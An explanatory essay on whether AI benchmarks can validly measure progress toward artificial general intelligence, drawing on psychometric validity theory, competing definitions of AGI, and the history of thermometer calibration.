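# Can benchmarks validly measure progress toward artificial general intelligence?

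## What does it mean for a test of intelligence to be valid?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, though researchers disagree over the exact definition. People mostly use benchmarks to judge how close such a machine is. A benchmark is a fixed procedure for testing AI systems, consisting of a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a claim about what the score shows. Each question or puzzle in a benchmark is called an item. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so a benchmark stands in for the rest. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that researchers often go further and treat a good score as evidence of broader capabilities.

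Lawmakers also rely on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and it lists benchmarks as one way to identify those models (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). It therefore matters whether benchmark scores mean what people take them to mean, which is the question of validity. Psychologists faced this question long before AI researchers did, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

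### The parts of a benchmark

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. They broke each benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. One of their examples is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

The phenomenon is what the designers want to know about, here mathematical reasoning over several steps. The task is what the system has to do, which in GSM8K is to answer a short word problem. For example, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people; how many does each person get? (Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.) Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) write in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that each problem takes between two and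 eight steps, and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. They kept about 1,000 problems for testing and released the rest for training. The metric is the scoring rule. Here an answer of 6 is marked correct, any other answer is marked wrong, and the score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. The claim is what somebody concludes from the score. OpenAI claimed only that the problems are "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models".

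Things can go wrong between any two of these parts. A model may miss a problem because it misread the question, so a low score can reflect weak reading as well as weak reasoning. It may also make a mistake in the multiplication. The OpenAI team saw this happen often and gave its models a calculator, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of many models, had the models do their own arithmetic. Two GSM8K scores can therefore depend on different mixtures of skills. Scores also depend on how much working a model writes out. One of OpenAI's smaller models solved 20.6% of the problems after training on full solutions and 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The metric also gives full credit to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, which Cobbe and colleagues admit does occur.

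Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they want more clarity wherever readers extend its results from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Many other benchmarks did worse in the review. About 22% did not define the phenomenon they were meant to measure, nearly half of the definitions given were contested, and only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from the same review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading. That conclusion is stronger than these figures support, since a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its designers have not shown that it does. The figures do establish that readers often have no way to tell whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

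### What a construct is

Psychologists call attributes like mathematical reasoning, intelligence, anxiety and cheerfulness constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which made the term standard, defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Height is different because anyone can check it with a tape measure. Kearns argues that a language model's capabilities are also constructs, because we can observe its answers to particular problems but not its "mathematical ability".

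Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a test measures, as an example from Cronbach and Meehl shows. Suppose that scores on a questionnaire correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measurements have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) If the only aim is to predict sweaty palms, nothing more needs explaining. But a psychologist who says that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety must also consider that it might instead pick out students who care a great deal about academic success. The sweating fits both interpretations equally well.

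To choose between them, the psychologist needs other evidence. If the questionnaire measures academic ambition, the result should change when the threat is to the students' money instead of their grades. If it measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their friends, and their scores should have little to do with career aims or social class. Each of these checks relies on a theory about what anxious and ambitious people do. A construct gets its meaning from such a theory, so no single behaviour can stand in for it. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about hunger in animals. The hours since the last feeding are easy to record, but they don't account for how much energy the animal has used since, so a researcher who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will not accept them as a measure of it.

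### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable when it gives the same result each time under the same conditions. Reliability is much easier to establish than validity, and people sometimes confuse the two. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" based on their solving times. The times may be perfectly accurate, but speed at sudoku is still a poor guide to who is smarter.

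Suppose a mathematics test has 100 problems and accepts answers only in a strict computer format. Model A solves 90 problems but garbles the format on 50 of those, so it scores 40. Model B solves 60 and never garbles the format, so it scores 60. The testers repeat the test a week later with the same settings and get the same scores. The test is perfectly reliable, but the model that solves more problems scores lower because of formatting. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured answers of this sort, and producing that structure can itself be difficult for models.

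Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity at opposite ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, while validity shows in agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. In the invented case, a retest in the same format would not have revealed the fault, but a test that took answers in ordinary sentences would have, with scores of 90 and 60. Only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks used any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so more runs and better error bars could make many of them more reliable, but would not correct a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

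### Kinds of validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association set out to decide what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl's article grew out of that work, and Campbell and Fiske's followed four years later. Four terms from this period recur throughout the debate over AI benchmarks.

A test has content validity when its items are a fair sample of everything the tester wants to measure. Benchmarks that reuse questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, can lack content validity. Contestants may not use calculators, so problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark made only of such problems leaves out large numbers, and Bean and colleagues warn that its scores would not carry over to problems with large numbers.

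Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict a relevant outcome outside the test. The content of the test may not matter in itself. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. OpenAI Five's wins against top human players in the video game Dota 2 failed to predict how the system would fare against the public. It had the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, but within days players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably, as Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

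Convergent validity means that different tests of one construct agree with each other. Campbell and Fiske reprint a 1934 study that measured courtesy, honesty, poise and "school drive" in schoolchildren, both through ratings by classmates and through a word-association test. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16. The word-association test was unreliable, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because a perfect match between the underlying traits would still have produced correlations of about .5. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with one another at .63 to .78, which suggests that the children were mostly recording a general impression of each classmate.

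A valid test also needs discriminant validity, which means that it should correlate more strongly with tests of the same construct than with tests of other constructs. The classic failure is a social intelligence test from George Washington University. Three of its parts correlated with each other at .23 to .31, but with parts of a test of general mental alertness at .29 to .48. These results gave no reason to believe that social intelligence was a separate construct. Kearns applies the same argument to AI. A model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. But if mathematics scores correlate just as strongly with scores on history trivia, the evidence supports only a general ability to do well on benchmarks, not a distinct ability called "mathematical reasoning".

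Construct validity is a broader concept, the degree to which all the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Intelligence is one of the cases for which Cronbach and Meehl introduced it, where no outside outcome or list of contents is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured".

Later theory treats validity as a property of how test scores are interpreted, though people still speak of "valid tests" and some theorists still hold that validity is a property of the test. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American rulebook for test makers, defines validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores" for their proposed uses. NISS (2015) quotes this definition from the 2014 edition and adds that each use needs its own evidence. For example, someone might cite the same GSM8K score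 as evidence that a model can solve grade-school word problems, that it can reason, or that AGI is near. Showing that the score supports the first claim does not show that it supports the other two.

### Chess and the circularity problem

Chess is the best-known case of a score that people overinterpreted. In the 1970s many researchers thought that playing chess well required the full range of rational thought. Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist whom Chollet quotes, had some evidence for this from psychological studies, which showed that human players plan, evaluate positions, search their memories and learn in several different ways. Chess became, to some extent, a "representative measure of both human and computer intelligence", a phrase that *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) cites. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching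 through enormous numbers of possible moves, but neither the machine nor the knowledge that went into it proved useful for anything except similar board games. Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, describing chess programs as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding".

Newell was right to infer general intelligence from chess skill in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and Chollet argues that this learning makes the skill a sign of general intelligence. The inference fails for a machine that acquired the skill another way. Psychologists would say that the test lacked measurement invariance, meaning that it did not measure the same thing in the same way in people and machines.

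An old complaint against this kind of reasoning is that critics drop every test as soon as a machine passes it, so no evidence could ever persuade them. The historian Pamela McCorduck noted that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. The complaint is fair against anyone who rejects a test only because a machine has passed it. But there was another reason to reject chess, because if it required general abilities, a champion machine would have them, and Deep Blue clearly did not.

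This check is much harder to make on present-day systems, because they do many things well. Yet researchers continue to choose tasks by what they demand of people. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that researchers still treat success on fixed tasks as a sign of an underlying trait. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) discusses a *Nature* article in which Chen and colleagues argue, from a series of increasingly demanding tests, that leading language models already meet reasonable standards of general intelligence. The objection is that adding tests helps only if each one measures the ability people take it to measure. People can also agree on a model's results but disagree about what they mean. According to *Definitional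 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this happened when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in a model in 2023. The two sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

Designers of an intelligence test start with a definition of intelligence and use it to choose tasks. A system attempts the tasks and receives a score, which other people then cite as evidence of how intelligent the system is. None of these steps tests the definition, so if the definition is wrong, the conclusion inherits the error. This happened with chess, which people treated as a measure of intelligence until they looked at what else Deep Blue could do.

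## What do AGI benchmarks assume intelligence to be?

Early writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then advanced more slowly than computing, and most researchers narrowed the definition to tasks that a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have narrowed it again to economically valuable computer tasks, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Each change also altered what an AGI test should contain, so making coffee would belong in a test based on the original definition but not the latest one.

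What an AGI benchmark should measure depends heavily on how general intelligence is defined. One definition equates it with earning reward in all computable environments, another with learning new skills efficiently, a third with having the full range of human cognitive abilities, and a fourth with doing economically valuable work.

### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit people, dogs, robots and computer programs alike. They collected informal definitions from experts and drew out a common idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to it, such as a maze or a game of chess. In each round the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward.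 The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ(π) is the intelligence score of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it.
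- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment for about one millionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement matters because the weights largely determine which agents rank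 highest.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess, but the measure gives little weight to an environment that complex, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked best. The crude learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it would score higher because it would pick up simple patterns in many environments.

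Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. To find K for an environment, a tester would have to find the shortest program that describes it and rule out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether such a program will ever stop. A tester can therefore find a short program but cannot always prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the formula into a practical test "is not straightforward".

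A deeper problem, which unlimited computing power would not solve, is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that this hardly matters, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But in their formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If a switch makes one environment 20 bits more complex and leaves another unchanged, the first one's weight falls by a factor of about a million relative to the second's.

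Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can determine whether an agent scores near the top or the bottom. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same reference machine. They constructed an environment in which the first action AIXI would choose leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If the test uses a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top score.

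Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to define natural machines so that only those are allowed. One could require that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter thus showed that the rankings produced by the measure, which Hutter had helped devise, are "entirely subjective".

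### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

Chollet rejects the idea of a single scale for all possible minds. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no problem-solving method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. Any method, including human intelligence, can only be good at some range of problems. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow when asked for the longest route.

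Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The first of the definition's four ingredients is scope, the range of tasks considered and the value placed on each. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people because those are the only ones we can meaningfully assess.

Priors are the information about a task that a system has before it starts to learn. Chollet measures them by what fraction of the shortest solution the system's starting state supplies. If a developer writes the whole solution into the program, the priors are 1 and the system has learned nothing.

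Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Suppose one learner masters a task in ten lessons and another needs a hundred. Only the first ten lessons count as experience for the quick learner, even if it sits through the other ninety, while all hundred count for the slow learner.

Generalization difficulty is the extent to which the test requires something that training did not. It is zero if the simplest rule from training also works in the test. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a line: −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, whose correct label is "true", but a learner that had stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed.

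For each task, the formula is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope, with more valuable tasks counting for more. Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program, so this formula cannot be computed exactly either, and he speaks of using a computable approximation.

A designer who accepts this definition will look for unfamiliar tasks that need as little prior knowledge as possible. Chollet would allow only knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. His ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids instead of words, follow that rule. He does not present his definition as the "one true" definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation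 of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. If that doubt is justified, a system could do badly on a test of efficient learning and still be intelligent in other ways.

### Human abilities and paid work

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI more directly by comparison with people, as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They take ten broad abilities from this theory, and a system must have all of them to count as AGI. Their tasks include remembering the gist of a story, keeping a musical beat and reacting quickly to a signal. They leave out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge,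 and they say their measure does not directly predict automation.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester who follows this definition would sample from tasks people are paid to do, so keeping a beat would matter only to the extent that someone pays for it. The tester would also have to decide what "most" means, because the charter does not say whether to count tasks, hours or wages. Whether a system qualifies as AGI could also change while the system stays the same. For example, if cheap software took over bookkeeping and the price of bookkeeping collapsed, bookkeeping would make up a smaller share of economically valuable work.

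### A system that passes one test and fails another

Suppose a company builds an office system by loading it with worked solutions to the routines of several hundred occupations. The system works unsupervised and outperforms people at 60% of all paid work, measured by wages. But it remembers nothing from one day to the next, and the company has to rebuild part of the system whenever an employer changes a procedure. Another company builds a small learning system that starts out knowing almost nothing. After a few examples, it can master any procedure that fits on two pages, but it can't master longer ones, so no employer could give it a whole job.

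By OpenAI's definition, the office system is AGI and the learner is far from it. Chollet's formula can reverse that ranking. Suppose both systems reach a skill of 0.9 on a procedure they can both handle, such as a two-page routine for refunding customers. The office system started with 0.7 of the solution, got another 0.2 from training and worked out the remaining 0.1 itself, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.1. The learner started with 0.1, got 0.3 from training and worked out the remaining 0.6, so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.35. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count the office system as AGI, because it cannot store new memories.

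Both rankings are correct answers to different questions. The office system matters more to a government that wants to know which jobs are at risk, while the learner matters more to someone who wants to know whether a machine could cope with a situation its developers never foresaw.

Results for real systems also vary with the kind of test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the tradition of Chollet's. That was with the standard harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and inputs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. On AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, it scored 41.4%, according to a Chinese trade-press article, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). The two tests have no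 common unit and the office tasks may be harder, so these figures alone do not prove that Astra is better at learning than at office work. But a reader who saw only one of the scores could easily misjudge the model.

### How often designers define what they measure

Readers can allow for such differences only if designers say what they mean to measure. The review by Bean and colleagues, published in November 2025, gives the best evidence on how often they do, although it covers language model benchmarks in general, not just tests of AGI. The team narrowed down 46,114 papers from leading conferences using keyword searches, AI screening and manual checks. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then assessed the remaining 445 benchmarks.

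Since 78.2% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon and 47.8% of those definitions were contested, only about 41% had a widely agreed definition. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they were fairly generous about what counted. For example, they accepted an argument that the tasks reflected real programming work. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged .524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are less exact than they look.

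All four definitions of AGI are contested, but that doesn't necessarily make them bad. A designer who states which one a benchmark uses at least tells readers how to interpret the score, and Bean and colleagues recommend doing this where no consensus exists.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for general ability?

Some critics think that no definition of intelligence can make a general benchmark valid. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its name from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The last door is labelled "Everything Else", and it leads outside. The paper argues that a benchmark cannot cover general ability either, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular time and place.

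Their main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests. GLUE's designers asked colleagues informally for ideas, received 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. All the tests are in English. ImageNet was meant to cover "the entire world of objects", but in one analysis 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

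Raji and colleagues explicitly set AGI aside and discuss narrower abilities such as understanding language. But their argument is even stronger for AGI, because general intelligence includes more than understanding language.

Bean and colleagues treat benchmark items as a sample from a larger set of possible items. A finite sample can represent a much larger whole. For example, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters will usually come within about three percentage points of the truth, however many millions of voters there are. But pollsters have a list of voters, or something close to it, and nobody has a list of all the tasks that require intelligence. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from readily available datasets.

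A definition of intelligence can help to fill this gap. OpenAI's definition points to the tasks people are paid to do, a population that a tester could at least roughly list. The definitions from Chollet and from Hendrycks and colleagues do not supply a list, but they give reasons for including some tasks and leaving out others. Raji and colleagues similarly say that testers should choose tasks systematically or based on specific theories of the abilities involved. Their objection is therefore very damaging to a collection like GLUE, and less so to a test built on an explicit theory. Such a test still depends on the theory being right, and adding more items will not correct a wrong theory.

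### Is AGI a construct at all?

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and deny that there is anything definite to measure. They call AGI a "vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it precisely, as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That criterion can be checked, but profit depends on prices and competitors as well as on what a system can do, so precision alone does not make it a good measure of intelligence.

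A test score cannot be evidence that a word applies unless the word has a settled meaning. Many scientific terms begin as loose everyday ideas, so researchers choose one clear version before they measure anything. *The Benchmark Trap* describes this procedure, which it takes from Wallach and colleagues. "Mathematical ability" means different things to an engineer and a cognitive scientist, so a tester must first fix a meaning for a given purpose and then build and check the test against it. The same can be done for AGI. Hanna and Bender are right that companies have a financial interest in how people define AGI. That interest is a reason to examine a definition closely, but it does not make AGI unmeasurable.

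One safeguard is to fix the definition before seeing the results. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the human-abilities approach does this by taking its ten areas from earlier psychological theory, so nobody can quietly drop the ones where a favoured system does badly. The paper also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether showing an ability only when prompted is enough.

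This reply shows only that researchers can measure several specified things, each of which somebody calls AGI. The office system and the learner show that these things differ. A score can support the claim that a system meets one stated definition, but not the claim that AGI has arrived in some further, unspecified sense. Hanna and Bender's criticism therefore still applies to many public statements. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it is unclear what result could have proved them wrong.

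## How can a test be validated when nothing independent measures intelligence?

Someone who doubts a bathroom scale can put a known weight on it. Nobody can check an intelligence test that way, because nobody has a better method for establishing a person's or machine's intelligence beforehand. A teacher's opinion or a score on another test is also fallible evidence of intelligence. Physicists once had the same problem with temperature, and they overcame it without finding an independent standard.

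### How physicists came to trust thermometers

A liquid thermometer shows how far a liquid has expanded, and the user infers the temperature using a rule that relates expansion to temperature. To test that rule, someone would have to compare the expansion with the true temperature, which they could find only by using a thermometer. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, calls this the "problem of nomic measurement" in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. NYU lecture notes with the same title summarise how physicists dealt with it.

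Thermometer makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, and divided the space between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid in the thermometer expands evenly with temperature. But thermometers with different liquids disagreed between the two marks. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. Even the boiling point was hard to determine, and in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the problems in thermometry, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

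In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to give a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the thermometers should have read 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. To settle the matter, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted.

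Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, relied on a much weaker assumption. If a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass read 354 and mercury in a kind of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340, so Regnault chose air. He needed almost no theory of heat, only the principle that an object has one temperature at a time. He even used mercury thermometers to make small corrections inside his air thermometer, where their errors were too small to matter.

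In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of hot and cold. Physicists eventually developed the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of tiny particles and accounts for why mercury expands. People then trusted the thermometer over the feeling. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast explains, researchers begin from an imperfect position and use the results to correct it.

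Intelligence testing went through a similar change. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test, an ancestor of modern IQ tests, because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. In 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would now trust the score and look for what had misled the teachers.

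### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), nothing in principle prevents building scales for mental abilities as physicists built theirs for temperature. Regnault checked thermometers by varying the glass and the density of the air, which should not affect a good thermometer's readings. A tester can run a similar check without an agreed definition of intelligence, by rewording problems or changing the answer format and rejecting a benchmark if the scores change a lot.

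A consistency check can only reject bad measures, because a test can give consistent results without being valid. Chang also points out that the check may not identify a single best type of instrument, since several types could each be consistent and still disagree. AI testers could easily face this problem with tests of learning and of office work, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

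Physicists also had advantages that AI testers lack. Boiling water gave anyone roughly the same fixed point, but AI testers have no way to produce a system with a known level of intelligence. They usually substitute average human performance, which depends on which humans take the test. Physicists could also make water hotter before they could measure how much hotter it was. Developers can raise most of a model's scores by training it more, but the extra training may add knowledge, practice with test formats and reasoning ability all at once, so it is hard to tell which the scores reflect.

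The principle that an object has one temperature at a time has no clear equivalent in AI testing either. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness. A defender of the benchmark can reply that a model with a different harness is a different system, but then somebody has to decide which software counts as part of the system. Companies also train models to do well on benchmarks, a problem with no counterpart in measuring temperature.

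The biggest difference is that physicists eventually had a theory that explained their measurements. It let them treat the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory as the same quantity, even though they measured the two in different ways. Anyone who wants to put people and language models on one scale of intelligence needs a theory that justifies treating intelligence in both as the same quantity.

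### Three accounts of construct validity

Suppose a laboratory presents 200 puzzles as a test of general reasoning. Psychologists have developed three main accounts of what the laboratory would have to show to validate the test.

Cronbach and Meehl's account relies on a nomological network, the set of predicted relations among constructs and observations that gives a construct its meaning. The laboratory would write down what else good reasoners should be able to do, what should have little relation to reasoning, and what should make reasoning harder. At least some of these predictions must concern observable things. The puzzles are a valid test to the extent that the scores match the predictions, and successes on very different kinds of prediction count for more than repeated successes on one kind. Testers check the theory and the test together, rather than establishing one first.

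The results from a network can also correct its starting assumptions, even when those assumptions determined which tasks were tested. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist builds an intelligence test from vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, spotting similarities, reaction time and a few other simple tasks. Only the first four correlate with each other, so the psychologist drops the rest and decides that intelligence is skill with words. But a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the tester explains entirely by gestures, turns out to correlate strongly with the same four. Skill with words can't explain that, so the psychologist has to revise the definition again.

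A network can sometimes yield a rough figure for validity. Suppose that psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least 36% does reflect it. The share that reflects creativity would then be between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists test their measures against networks, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

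Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick combined the older kinds of validity into one concept that also covers the social consequences of using a test. Kane treats validation as an argument whose steps *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a model solves 90% of the laboratory's 200 puzzles, and the laboratory then lets it run experiments unsupervised. The laboratory must show that it marked the answers correctly, that the model would do about as well on other puzzles of the same kind, that puzzle-solving carries over to laboratory work, and that the expected performance is good enough to justify removing the supervisor.

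More puzzles help only with generalisation. Even 20,000 of them would not show that solving puzzles carries over to running experiments. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". For AI systems, different groups often supply the links, which makes it harder to join them into one argument.

Some theorists think this account covers too much. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that it mixes the question of what a score means with the question of whether people should use it for a given purpose. Even if the laboratory is right that its model reasons well, it might be wrong to leave the model unsupervised.

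*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it does not measure reading ability. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects scores instead of how it relates to other attributes. To meet this definition, the laboratory would have to find something in the model that can properly be called reasoning and show that it produces the right answers. For example, it might disable that part of the model and check whether the puzzle scores fall sharply while the model's knowledge of facts remains intact.

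### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models better than Borsboom's causal account. He objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as a reasoner would. By then, researchers had traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside models, but nothing as broad as reasoning. A supporter of Borsboom could conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do whether or not they name something inside the model.

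Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane concentrate on what people do with scores and give little help in working out what "reasoning" means. Kane does accept that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a supporting network. The accounts can also be combined. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which Freiesleben wrote with Sebastian Zezulka, applies Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks. In Freiesleben's view, the network supplies the meaning, Kane's argument covers the practical use of scores, and a causal explanation can be added if someone finds one.

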